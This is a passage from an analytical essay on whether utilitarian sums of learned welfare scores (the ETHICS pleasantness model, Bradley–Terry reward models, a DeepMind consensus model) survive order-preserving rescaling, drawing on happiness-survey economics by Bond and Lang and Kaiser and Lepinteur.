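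Pair accuracy stays the same under every order-preserving rescaling. ALBERT-xxlarge would still get 81.9 percent if someone cubed all its scores or passed them through a sigmoid. Accuracy therefore cannot show that a gap of 4 points is a bigger difference in pleasantness than a gap of 2.

Affine changes with the same a and b for everyone never flip a verdict based on summed scores for a fixed group, but other order-preserving changes can. The choice of zero and unit can therefore be ignored, but the rankings leave far more than that undetermined. The 1944 theorem cannot determine the rest, because it relies on choices among gambles, which the workers did not make.

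### What the training loss fixes

The developers graded the model by accuracy but trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the more pleasant scenario and σ is the logistic function. Rescaling the scores changes this loss but not the accuracy.

Suppose many annotators compare the same two scenarios, and a share p of them chooses the first. If d is the gap between the scores, the average loss is

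−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. The gap d then equals the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 1.10 if annotators split three to one and 2.20 if they split nine to one.

If the annotators all agree, p is 1 and the derivative is negative at every gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. It is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. A theorem by Sun and colleagues points to the same problem. Their bound on the error in an estimated gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, with p close to the true share, so the bound grows very large when p is near 0 or 1. They recommend comparing items that are fairly close in reward.

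Each pair enters the ETHICS loss as a single ranking, so a four-to-three split among the seven relabelers counts the same as a unanimous vote. Had the developers used the votes, a four-to-three split would have implied a score gap of 0.29. They also discarded sets with substantial disagreement, which made the labels cleaner but removed evidence about the size of the gaps. Takeshita and Rzepka likewise excluded split decisions, although agreement on their wellbeing pairs was only slight, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Rankings also omit other possible signs of how strong a preference was, such as how long each worker took to decide.

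In practice the gaps stay finite, partly because the network uses the same weights for every scenario and so cannot widen one gap without affecting others. If it can't distinguish between pairs with opposite labels, their gap settles near the log odds of the labels among those pairs. But the gap measures how well the network can predict the ranking, so a large gap may reflect a small improvement that is easy to predict.

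The other reason is that developers restrain the training. ETHICS used weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the network. A simplified model shows how such a penalty can affect a sum. Suppose that annotators always agree, that a pair occurs n times in the data, and that training adds a penalty of λd²/2 for the pair's gap d. The best gap then solves n/(1 + e^d) = λd.

| Penalty λ | Gap if the pair occurs once | Gap if the pair occurs 20 times |
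|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 3.91 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 5.83 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 7.84 |

Suppose that if we choose A over B, Ann gains an improvement that occurs 20 times in the data, while Ben and Carla each lose an improvement that occurs once. With a penalty of 0.1, Ann's gain of 3.91 exceeds the combined loss of about 3.27, so A has the higher total. With a penalty of 0.01, her gain is 5.83 and the combined loss is 6.72, so B has the higher total. Both sets of scores put every pair in the right order. Real weight decay acts on the network's weights instead of on each gap, so the effect in ETHICS could be larger or smaller.

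Stopping time has a similar effect. Without a penalty, the gap for an undisputed pair grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. The gap for a pair that occurs 20 times stays about ln 20, or 3 points, larger than the gap for a pair that occurs once, so the ratio between the two gaps shrinks as training continues.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry reward models because their scores are unbounded and hard to interpret. Its alternative predicts probabilities over a finite set of ratings, which bounds the scores. It can also learn from labels of good, normal and bad, which tie the scores to something outside the comparisons. But the ratings are still ordinal, so anyone who adds them must decide how far apart neighboring ratings are, as with the health survey.

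### Similar accuracy from an untrained direction

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) got a pleasantness score almost without using the rankings. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, from an OpenAI model they had not trained on the task, and found the single direction along which the scenarios' embeddings varied most. A scenario's position along that direction ordered 73.9 percent of test pairs correctly, close to the 74.6 percent BERT-large achieved after training on the full task. With 300 directions, their best accuracy was 81.84 percent.

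In the version with one direction, the labels determined only which end was more pleasant and where to put a classification threshold, while the spacing of the scores came from the embeddings. BERT-large's spacing came from the logistic loss and the limits on its training, so there is no reason to expect the two sets of scores to give the same sums.

Even if a score is accurate, the language model may not use it. *Representation Engineering* (2023) used the ETHICS scenarios to compare several ways of finding a utility direction in Llama 2's internal activity. Logistic regression found the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's behavior. Doing the same to some less accurate directions had a marked effect.

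### Adding the published scores

RoBERTa-large gives "I won $100,000" a score of 15.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. A scenario in which the narrator's mother promises $10 today scores 6.3, and the same promise for tomorrow scores 6.0. Under action A, Ann wins $100,000 and Ben has a half-empty cup. Under action B, Ann gets the promise for today and Ben gets the promise for tomorrow. A larger version adds Carla, who is in the same position as Ben under both actions.

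We can exponentiate these scores to recover Bradley–Terry strengths. We can also apply a sigmoid centered at 0.2, the score of "My cup is half full", to get the probability that each scenario is ranked as more pleasant than that one.

| Numbers added | Ann and Ben: A | Ann and Ben: B | With Carla: A | With Carla: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 13.5 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 18.3 |
| Strengths | 3.99 million | 948 | 3.99 million | 1,351 |
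| Probabilities | 1.13 | 1.99 | 1.26 | 2.99 |

The published scores favor action A in the two-person case and action B in the three-person case. Using the probabilities changes the two-person verdict to B, and using the strengths changes the three-person verdict to A. All three sets of numbers order the test pairs the same way, so they have the same accuracy, 79.5 percent. Neither action rank-dominates the other, because A has both the highest and the lowest scores.

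The rankings fit both the published scale and the scale of strengths, so anyone who picks the one with more plausible results is relying on their own views about money and pleasure. On the published scale, replacing a half-empty cup with $100,000 is worth 16.9 points, only about twice the 8.0 points for replacing it with $10 today. In strengths, the gain from the $100,000 is more than 7,000 times the gain from the $10. The developers caution that the utility values are "not ground truth".

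The example also assumes that scores can be compared between people. Workers ranked every scenario from the viewpoint of a typical American, so the model treats Ann and Ben as the same typical person. They ranked scenarios within small sets, so the relative scores of a lottery win and a half-empty cup depend largely on how the network generalizes.

### When the order is wrong

The same model gives "I won $101,101" a score of 11.5, below the 15.2 it gives to winning $100,000. If Ann wins the larger amount, A's two-person total falls from 13.5 to 9.8 and B has the higher total, even though A now leaves Ann $1,101 richer than before. Rescaling did not cause this reversal and cannot fix it, because every strictly increasing function keeps 11.5 below 15.2.

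An error in the order can pass the rescaling test. Suppose one action gives Ann $100,000, another gives her $101,101, and nobody else is affected. The model scores the smaller amount higher, so its verdict stays the same under every order-preserving rescaling, even though it is almost certainly wrong.

The model makes other errors of this kind. Seeing many starving people in Nigeria scores −7.8, while seeing one starving child there scores −10.9, so the worse sight gets the higher score. Wording also changes the score when the situation is the same. Calling Ben's cup half full instead of half empty adds 1.9 points, which is more than A's lead of 1.2 in the two-person case.

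Pair accuracy gives a rough idea of how errors accumulate. If the model orders each person's two outcomes correctly 81.9 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it orders every pair correctly 55 percent of the time for three people and 14 percent for ten. At the hard-test accuracy of 67.4 percent, those figures fall to 31 and 2 percent. A sum can still give the right verdict despite some mistakes, especially between outcomes that are nearly equal. But accuracy counts every pair the same, so it does not show whether the mistakes are small.

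The labels may also be wrong. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabeled 100 randomly chosen utilitarianism pairs, disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19 percent of them, and judged that 17 percent needed more context. With a sample this small, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 27 percent. Both have professional training in philosophy and regard their labels as more expert. But that training is less obviously an advantage in judging what a typical American finds pleasant, so some of the disagreements may be their errors rather than the crowdworkers'.

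They also object that pleasantness measures welfare only under hedonism, one form of utilitarianism. Under a theory that also values knowledge or friendship, a perfectly accurate pleasantness model could rank two lives in the wrong order.

### Choosing one response and adding across people

A correct order is enough for some tasks, such as picking the best of several chatbot responses. Sun and colleagues call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks any two items in the same order as their true rewards. They propose an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model that trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison, and uses the classifier's raw output as the score. These scores differ from Bradley–Terry scores, but if the order is the same, the difference doesn't affect which response is picked, because picking the best one requires only comparing two scores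 at a time.

Adding scores across people also requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. An increasing rescaling can change which is larger, as the logarithm did in the first example with Ann and Ben. This can happen even if the scores are ordered consistently across all prompts or all people, because consistent ordering determines only which of two scores is higher.

The ETHICS developers also tried their model on a trolley problem, in which a train is heading for three people and the narrator can divert it toward one. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and not pulling it scored −7.9, which they describe as consistent with utilitarianism. The model gave each version of the story a single score instead of adding up scores for the people in it, so pulling the lever would still score higher under any increasing rescaling.

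A utilitarian would score the four people on the tracks separately. If death has the same score for each of them, and survival has the same higher score, pulling the lever gives one low score and three high ones, while not pulling it gives three low scores and one high one. Pulling therefore rank-dominates, and the verdict depends only on the order of the scores. If the people were to receive $10 gifts and lottery prizes instead, the verdict may also depend on the sizes of the differences between scores.

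## Happiness surveys: published rankings reversed, and how much rescaling it takes

Economists were arguing about order-preserving rescalings of happiness before machine-learning models scored it. Researchers ask large groups of people how happy they are, turn the answers into numbers and compare the groups' averages. An average is a sum divided by the number of people, so rescaling each person's happiness can reverse a ranking of averages just as it can reverse a utilitarian verdict. Economists have tried this on well-known findings and measured how far they had to depart from the usual scale to reverse them.

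### Three answers and a hidden scale

The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy," "pretty happy" or "not too happy." Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, treat each answer as an interval on a hidden, continuous scale. A person answers "very happy" if their happiness is above an upper cutoff, and "not too happy" if it is below a lower one. The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so a researcher can set the cutoffs at 0 and 1. If happiness in a group follows a normal distribution, the shares giving each answer then determine the group's mean and standard deviation.

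One of their cases is Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered families in public housing a rental voucher they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10 percent. Years later, researchers asked the happiness question of families who had moved with a voucher and of comparable families in a control group.

| Answer | Control group (%) | Moved with a voucher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2 | 26.2 |
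| Pretty happy | 47.0 | 56.4 |
| Not too happy | 28.8 | 17.4 |

On a normal curve, the lowest 28.8 percent of people are at least 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest 24.2 percent are at least 0.70 above it. The control group's cutoffs are therefore 1.26 standard deviations apart. They are also 1 unit apart by definition, so the standard deviation is 0.79 and the mean is 0.44. The same steps give the movers a standard deviation of 0.63 and a mean of 0.60. (Bond and Lang label 0.79 and 0.63 as variances, but the shares and their own formulas show that they are standard deviations.)

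The movers have the higher mean, but the control group is more spread out. Two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and unequal standard deviations s₁ and s₂ always cross, in the sense that they have the same share of people above the point

(m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂).

Here that point is 1.20, and about 17 percent of each group lies above it. A larger share of the control group lies above any higher level, so neither group has first-order dominance (rank dominance for whole distributions) over the other. Bond and Lang can stretch the scale above 1.20 until the control group has the higher mean. This changes nobody's answer, because everyone stays on the same side of both cutoffs.

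Bond and Lang's theorem covers any two distributions that have the same unbounded shape and differ only in center and spread. The cumulative distributions cross unless the spreads are exactly equal, and spreads estimated from large samples almost never are. Bond and Lang conclude that surveys of this kind can almost never rank the mean happiness of two groups without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

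A group can even give better answers and have a lower fitted mean. In one of their invented examples, 55 percent of each group are "not too happy," but 20 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B are "very happy." The fitted means are −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B. The extra "very happy" answers imply that A is more spread out, and because more than half of each group lies below 0, a wider spread lowers the mean.

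### The log-normal reversal

Bond and Lang also reverse rankings with a smooth function. Suppose a group's hidden happiness h is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replace h with e^(ch), where c is positive. The result has a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of very happy people. To find its mean, we multiply e^(ch) by the normal density and integrate. The exponent in that product is

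ch − (h − μ)²/(2σ²) = cμ + c²σ²/2 − (h − μ − cσ²)²/(2σ²).

The last term belongs to a normal density centered at μ + cσ², which integrates to 1. The mean is therefore exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by c leaves μ + cσ²/2, so the rescaled ranking gives a group credit for its variance as well as its mean, and c determines how much. Two groups tie when

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

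For Moving to Opportunity, the two groups' means are equal at c = 2(0.596 − 0.444) / (0.631 − 0.403), or about 1.33. At c = 1 the movers still have the higher mean, 2.22 to 2.14, but above 1.33 the control group does.

If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, the formula gives a negative c. The rescaling function is then −e^(ch), which is strictly increasing for negative c and stretches the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

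Bond and Lang apply this rescaling to Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers's finding that American women became less happy relative to men after the early 1970s. On the normal scale, women's lead over men fell from 0.071 in 1972–76 to 0.006 in 1998–2006. Women instead gain on men when the rescaling parameter c is −3.9 or lower. Even at −3.9 the scale is extreme, since "very happy" covers only −0.02 to 0, while "pretty happy" covers −1 to −0.02.

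Reversing the Easterlin paradox takes much less rescaling. Richard Easterlin observed in the 1970s that richer people in a country tend to be happier, but the country does not seem to become happier as it gets richer. In the empirical appendix to the 2019 journal version of their paper, Bond and Lang (2018) find that average happiness in the United States fell slightly as income per person rose. With rescaling, the relation turns positive at about c = −0.68 and becomes statistically significant at the 5 percent level at c = −2.25. For comparison, a c of about 2.1 in either direction would make happiness as skewed as American incomes.

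Rescaling can change country rankings almost completely. Bond and Lang ranked 57 countries by mean happiness with c = 2 and c = −2, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.156. Ghana fell from 1st to 55th and New Zealand rose from 27th to 1st, although Great Britain stayed in the top eight throughout. With a later wave of the same survey and slightly milder functions, the correlation was 0.19, and Nigeria went from first to last.

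But a critic cannot choose a new scale for each finding. Reversing the Moving to Opportunity result requires stretching the top of the scale, while reversing the Easterlin paradox requires stretching the bottom. Bond and Lang doubt that any one distribution would reverse both. They suggest that economists might agree on a "Tolstoy assumption," that unhappiness varies more than happiness does. Under that assumption, moving probably did make families happier, and Americans may have become happier as they got richer. Similarly, a tester who believes that a welfare model's scores understate differences at the bottom has to apply the correction to every verdict, including those the tester likes.

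These reversals also raise again the question of whether rescaling changes the measurement of happiness or the moral rule applied to it. Bond and Lang describe a scale stretched at the bottom as equivalent to a social welfare function that gives more weight to the least happy. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, insist that the two are distinct. On their view, a step between two unhappy answers may be a bigger change in how people feel than a step between two happy ones, and giving it a bigger number does not by itself give the unhappy priority.

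### Which findings depend on the unseen part of the scale

Kaiser and Vendrik ask which findings a researcher could reverse by changing only the numbers assigned to the answers, with everyone who gives the same answer still getting the same number. This depends on the share of people at or below each answer. If these shares all rise or all fall as income rises, or between one group and another, no increasing set of numbers can reverse the result, but if some rise while others fall, some increasing set will. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier argument about adding by steps, with shares in place of head counts.

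The condition holds in some of Bond and Lang's cases but not in others. No relabeling can reverse the Moving to Opportunity result, because fewer movers than control families were "not too happy" and more were "very happy." Relabeling also can't reverse the decline in women's happiness relative to men's. Between the two periods, the share of women who were "very happy" fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the share of men, and the share who were "not too happy" rose by 1.5. Bond and Lang's reversals of these two results come entirely from assumed differences among people who gave the same answer.

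The Easterlin paradox is different because the two extreme answers both became less common as the United States grew richer. For each one-unit increase in log income per person, the "very happy" share fell by 5.4 percentage points and the "not too happy" share by 2.5. With labels of 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls. With other labels, it rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy," a ratio Kaiser and Vendrik find conceivable. But no set of labels makes the rise statistically significant, since the p-value is 0.13 even when the top step is almost zero.

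They call reversals "highly speculative" when relabeling alone cannot produce them. These reversals depend on people at the far ends of the hidden scale, where a three-answer survey provides no evidence about who is happier than whom. The reversals also depend on the normal distribution's endless tails, although human biology presumably puts some limit on happiness.

Bond and Lang have a reasonable answer to part of this. Coarse categories can hide differences that affect an average. Most actors earn very little, but a few earn so much that the average is fairly high, so a survey with three income brackets could easily rank actors too low. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Later evidence favors Kaiser and Vendrik, at least for longer scales. When Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur asked people to rate their life satisfaction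 both in whole numbers and on a finer scale, the two ratings gave almost the same regression results. Other researchers have used response times to estimate how much happiness varies within each answer.

Longer scales also make exponential rescaling harder to believe. On a scale from 0 to 10, the function e^h makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Kaiser and Vendrik examined German survey data with such a scale and found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they examined.

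A welfare model that gives each person a separate number is closer to Kaiser and Vendrik's case than to Bond and Lang's, because the tester can see every score. If a model only sorts outcomes into good, normal and bad, the tester has to account for variation within those categories as well as the distances between them.

Michael Plant, a philosopher who defends treating happiness scales as cardinal, argues that people want others to understand their answers, so they use a numbered scale in the most obvious way, with equal steps. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* sets out four conditions for cardinal measurement: happiness comes in units, each reported point represents the same change, each person uses the scale consistently over time, and different people use it in the same way. The first condition either holds or fails, but the others can fail by degrees, and a small failure may do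 little harm. The rescaling test concerns the second condition. In their appendix, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups use the same cutoffs, which is relevant to the last two conditions, and rejected that assumption every time the data allowed a test.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing medians, because rescaling doesn't change their order. But when a survey offers only three answers, the medians often fall in the same category. In Moving to Opportunity, the median family in each group is "pretty happy," so the researcher again needs an assumption about how happiness is distributed within that category. If happiness is normally distributed, each group's median equals its mean on the normal scale. The movers' median is then higher, 0.60 to 0.44, and remains higher under every rescaling.

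### Measuring how uneven a scale is

It is more useful to know whether a mild rescaling reverses a result than whether any rescaling does. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) developed a measure of how much rescaling it takes to reverse a result and applied it to more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 published papers. Their June 2026 revision added a new experiment and reported somewhat less reassuring results.

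A scale with K answers has K − 1 steps between neighboring answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur set the total length of the scale to 1 and define the cost C of a rescaling as the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest standard deviation possible, which is √(K − 2)/(K − 1). C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. A scale with a C of 0.1 is as uneven as one that divides 90 percent of its length equally among all the steps and adds the other 10 percent to one of them.

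In the health survey described earlier, treatment plan A leaves the two patients in excellent and poor health, and plan B leaves them in very good and good health. The coding of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which puts plan A ahead instead of plan B, has a C of 0.56. Much milder codings can also reverse the ranking. The coding of 11, 7, 4, 2 and 0 has a C of only 0.17 and ties the plans at 11 each, so any further stretching of the top step gives plan A the higher total.

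To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) recruited 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed when they answered. The sliders started in random positions, and everyone first had to reproduce a given uneven pattern to show they understood the task. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, after corrections for low effort and for people who said they had meant to make the steps equal. About 36 percent said they wanted equal steps, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few exceeded 0.5.

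Other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and later reported it in feet and inches. The average height at each rating shows how far apart the ratings are, and this spacing gave a C of about 0.14. The same method gave 0.17 and 0.24 for weight in two surveys. When the researchers told a random half of participants to treat the life satisfaction scale as linear, the difference between the halves implied a C of 0.12.

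The slider result depends partly on the design. In the 2025 version of the experiment, the sliders started with equal steps and the average C was only 0.105. Random starting positions have an average C of about 0.3, so people who barely moved the sliders would look less linear than they are. The true figure could well lie between the two estimates. The average C may also overstate how uneven the shared scale is, because people deviate from equal steps in different ways and some of those deviations cancel out across people. The methods all show mildly unequal steps, but in the 2025 experiments they differed on which steps were larger.

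### Signs survive more often than sizes

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the regressions in 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, 28,522 coefficients in all. Each coefficient estimates how well-being changes with a factor such as income or marriage. For each one, they ran a separate regression at every cutoff on the scale to see how the chance of answering at or below that cutoff changes with the same factor. Rescaling can reverse the overall coefficient only if these effects differ in sign, in which case stretching the right gaps between adjacent answers will reverse it.

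For about 60 percent of the coefficients, some increasing rescaling reverses the sign. When C, which measures how uneven the rescaling is, is limited to the plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20, the share falls to about 25 percent. The 2025 version gave about 20 percent because its plausible range stopped at 0.15. Two other measures of unevenness give 28 and 30 percent.

Plausible rescalings reverse virtually none of the coefficients that the papers discuss and that are significant at the 5 percent level. So although a quarter of all the coefficients are reversible, this does not mean that a quarter of happiness research is wrong. Four-fifths of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers did not print, and many of these are close to zero. A coefficient also counts as reversible if one rescaling of the permitted size reverses it, even if most others do not. Estimates from natural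 experiments are harder to reverse than those for ordinary personal characteristics.

Statistical significance is less robust to rescaling. Plausible rescalings can remove it from about 85 percent of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, but 95 percent of results with p-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5 percent level under any increasing rescaling.

Relative effect sizes are the least stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate the ratio of unemployment's effect on well-being to that of log household income, which economists use to put a monetary value on unhappiness. Averaged across papers, the ratio can range from −2 to −5 under plausible rescalings, and from −1 to −10 under more extreme ones. In a separate analysis of 1.2 million Americans, no rescaling can change the sign of either effect. On the usual scale, a person with the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000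 more a year to offset the effect of unemployment. With C at 0.20, that figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

Bond and Lang found that the trade-off between unemployment and inflation in Europe also depends on how happiness is scaled. With normally distributed happiness, one percentage point of unemployment did as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation. Setting c to 0.375 lowered that figure to exactly 1, and setting it to −0.375 raised it to 2.06.

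Every increasing rescaling of welfare scores preserves who gains from an action and who loses, but a utilitarian verdict depends on the relative sizes of those gains and losses, which even a mild rescaling can change.

Surveys of trust and attitudes to risk have the same problems. In papers from the five most prestigious economics journals, 41 percent of the coefficients for well-being can be reversed by some increasing rescaling, compared with 56 percent for attitudes to risk and 58 percent for trust.

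### The mildest rescaling that flips a verdict

We can apply the same idea to learned welfare scores by looking for the smallest change in the scale that flips a verdict. We start from the model's own scale, on which every point has the same value. A rescaling f makes a point worth more at some scores than at others, and the slope of f at each score is the value of a point there. If we multiply f by a constant so that its slope averages 1 over the range of scores in the comparison, the standard deviation of the slope measures how uneven the rescaling is.

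Let D(u) be the number of people who score at least u under action A, minus the number under B. A's lead after rescaling is the length of the range times the average of slope × D. Without rescaling, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the lead is the length times m, the average of D. With rescaling, the average of slope × D is m plus the covariance of the slope and D. A covariance can never be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. To bring the lead to zero, the standard deviation of the slope must therefore be at least

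|m| / SD(D).

The mildest rescaling that reaches this limit has a slope of 1 − m(D(u) − m)/SD(D)² at each score u. If this slope is negative anywhere, the rescaling doesn't preserve order, and the tester has to search numerically for one that does. If one action rank-dominates the other, no order-preserving rescaling can reverse their ranking.

This is Kaiser and Lepinteur's solution for survey coefficients, applied to model scores instead of survey answers. On a scale with K categories, the standard deviation of the slope equals C√(K − 2). C suits model scores poorly because the same curve gets a smaller C when we divide the scale more finely. Kaiser and Lepinteur warned in 2025 that a severe distortion can have a small C on a scale with about 100 categories.

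In the first example with Ann and Ben, action A gives scores of 1 and 9, and action B gives 4 and 5. D is −1 between 1 and 4, 0 between 4 and 5, and 1 between 5 and 9. Its average is 1/8 and its standard deviation is 0.927, so the verdict can flip once the slope has a standard deviation of about 13 percent. The mildest rescaling that produces a tie makes each point worth 8 units between 1 and 4, 7 units between 4 and 5, and 6 units above 5. With the lowest score set to 0, the four scores become 0, 24, 31 and 55, so both actions total 55. A wins only if a point between 1 and 4 is worth less than 4/3 of a point above 5.

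The same calculation gives very different results for the other verdicts we have looked at.

| Comparison | Original totals | Unevenness at which the totals tie |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS scores, Ann and Ben | 13.5 to 12.3 | 7% |
| Scores of 1 and 9 against 4 and 5 | 10 to 9 | 13% |
| ETHICS scores, with Carla added | 11.8 to 18.3 | 26% |
| Two treatment plans, health survey | 6 to 7 | 30% |
| Scores of 2, 4 and 9 against 1, 5 and 6 | 15 to 12 | 54% |

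All five verdicts fail the complete rescaling test, but the ETHICS verdict for Ann and Ben takes far less rescaling to reverse than the last verdict in the table. The ETHICS verdict reverses once a point below 6 is worth about 16 percent more than a point above 6.3. The last verdict reverses only if a point between 4 and 5 is worth more than four times as much as a point between 1 and 2 or between 6 and 9.

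A tester can also look for the mildest rescaling within one family of functions that reverses the verdict. If we raise the scores of 1, 9, 4 and 5 to a power, the verdict for A survives until the exponent falls below about 0.74, so taking square roots (an exponent of 0.5) reverses it. But this threshold depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for Bradley–Terry scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves A's original lead at 1 point but lowers the threshold to about 0.06, which makes the verdict look much safer. The function −e^(−cu) doesn't have this problem. It reverses the verdict once c exceeds about 0.064, wherever zero is. At that value, each point is worth about 6 percent less than the one below it.

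### Evidence about a model's scale

Whether 13 percent is a lot depends on how uneven the model's scale might be. For a survey scale with 11 answers, Kaiser and Lepinteur's average C of 0.174 corresponds to a standard deviation of 52 percent. If the model's scale were that uneven, four of the five verdicts in the table could flip. But this is a worst case, because the mildest rescaling that flips a verdict has large slopes exactly where they hurt the winner. Most equally uneven rescalings would not change the verdict.

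We also have little reason to expect a welfare model to space its scores as survey respondents do. People who rate their lives from 0 to 10 see evenly spaced numbers, and many try to use equal steps. A model trained on comparisons has no such guide, and the gaps between its scores depend on how often pairs occur in the data, how strongly training penalizes large weights, and when training stops. A language model that rates scenarios from 1 to 10 is more like a survey respondent, but we would still have to check whether its steps are equal.

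Developers could measure part of the uncertainty by retraining the model with different penalties and stopping times and keeping the versions that predict comparisons equally well. If they fit an increasing curve from one version's scores to another's, the variation in its slope shows how much the scale depends on training choices. If the slope typically varied by 40 percent, a verdict that flips when it varies by 13 percent would be unsafe unless the developers had some other reason to trust the original scale. Close agreement between versions would be less informative, because they could all share the same distortion.

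Direct judgments about the size of welfare differences would be better evidence. Developers could ask people to place several outcomes on a line so that the distances match the differences in how good the outcomes would be for them, much as Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to do with the numbers on a survey scale. They could also use amounts of money, as Whitfill and Slocum did for chatbot responses. But a dollar may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one, so such amounts are safer for comparing one person's outcomes than for comparing different people's.

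Behavior can provide another check. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite work by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted almost linearly whether they would later quit. If a model's scores predicted behavior in the same way, a strongly curved rescaling would be harder to defend. But Bond and Lang point out that the resulting scale may depend on which outcome the researcher chooses. A scale based on suicide could differ from one based on quitting a job, and if the chosen outcome is what matters, it may be simpler to measure it directly.

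Evidence about where a scale is uneven is more useful to a tester than evidence about how uneven it is overall. If people's judgments show that a model understates differences at the bottom, the tester can correct for this and add the scores again. That correction could reverse the verdict for A in the two-person example, while the opposite correction would increase A's lead.

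## Systems that model each person separately and then combine the scores

The ETHICS model scores scenarios for one typical person. Other systems predict a separate score for each member of a group and then combine the scores into one choice. Their developers have tried adding the scores, rescaling them before adding, replacing them with ranks, and giving everyone's utility function the same length before averaging. The scores usually measure agreement with a statement or policy instead of welfare, but adding them raises the same problem.

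### Predicting who will agree with a statement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at the AI company DeepMind to write statements that a small group can agree on. Participants in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, read one person's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicted how strongly that person would agree. The system combined the predictions for each candidate and showed the group the candidate with the highest combined score.

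To train the reward model, the developers asked participants to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They converted each person's ratings into pairs and discarded pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less, which left 10,434 pairs. They then trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the person preferred. A pair rated 7 and 1 counted the same as a pair rated 5 and 3, so the training data lost most of the information about the size of the differences.

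The pairs also never compared one person with another. The model would fit the data equally well if we added 10 to every score it predicts for Ann on some question. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants, but their training data support neither assumption. The model puts everyone's scores on some common scale because it uses the same network for everyone. However, as with the ETHICS model, the gaps between scores are wider for preferences that are easy to predict, so a person who writes a clear opinion may have more influence on the total than someone who cares just as much but writes a vague one.

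### Inequality aversion as a partial rescaling test

The system can combine the predicted scores u₁, …, uₙ with any member of a family of welfare functions:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average, so it ranks statements in the same order as a utilitarian sum does. As α approaches 1, W approaches the nth root of the product of the scores, and as α goes to infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

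When α is between 0 and 1, the outer exponent doesn't affect which statement ranks highest, so the system is adding the scores after replacing each u with u^(1−α), an order-preserving rescaling for positive scores. At α = 1 it adds the logarithms of the scores, and above 1 it adds −u^(1−α), which also increases with u. Trying several values of α on the same scores therefore tests only some rescalings, because all these functions are concave. This test would detect the flip between scores of 1 and 9 and scores of 4 and 5, which happens at an α of about 0.26. It would miss the flip between scores of 2, 4 and 9 and scores of 1, 5 and 6, which requires a non-concave function such as the sigmoid.

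In the main evaluation, which had 530 participants in groups of five, the system selected statements by their average predicted score. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the selected statement 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.9 percent for a version that skipped the selection step. Selecting by the average also raised the agreement of the least satisfied participant.

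The developers then compared selecting statements by the average, the product and the lowest of the predicted scores. At most 291 people took part in this evaluation, since the others account for 1,396 of the 1,687 evaluation participants. If the choice of function mattered, the statements each function selected should have done best on that function when applied to participants' actual ratings. For example, statements selected by the lowest predicted score should have received the highest minimum ratings. None of the three functions had the expected advantage. The only difference distinguishable from chance was the opposite of what was expected, with statements selected by the average receiving higher minimum ratings than those selected by the lowest score.

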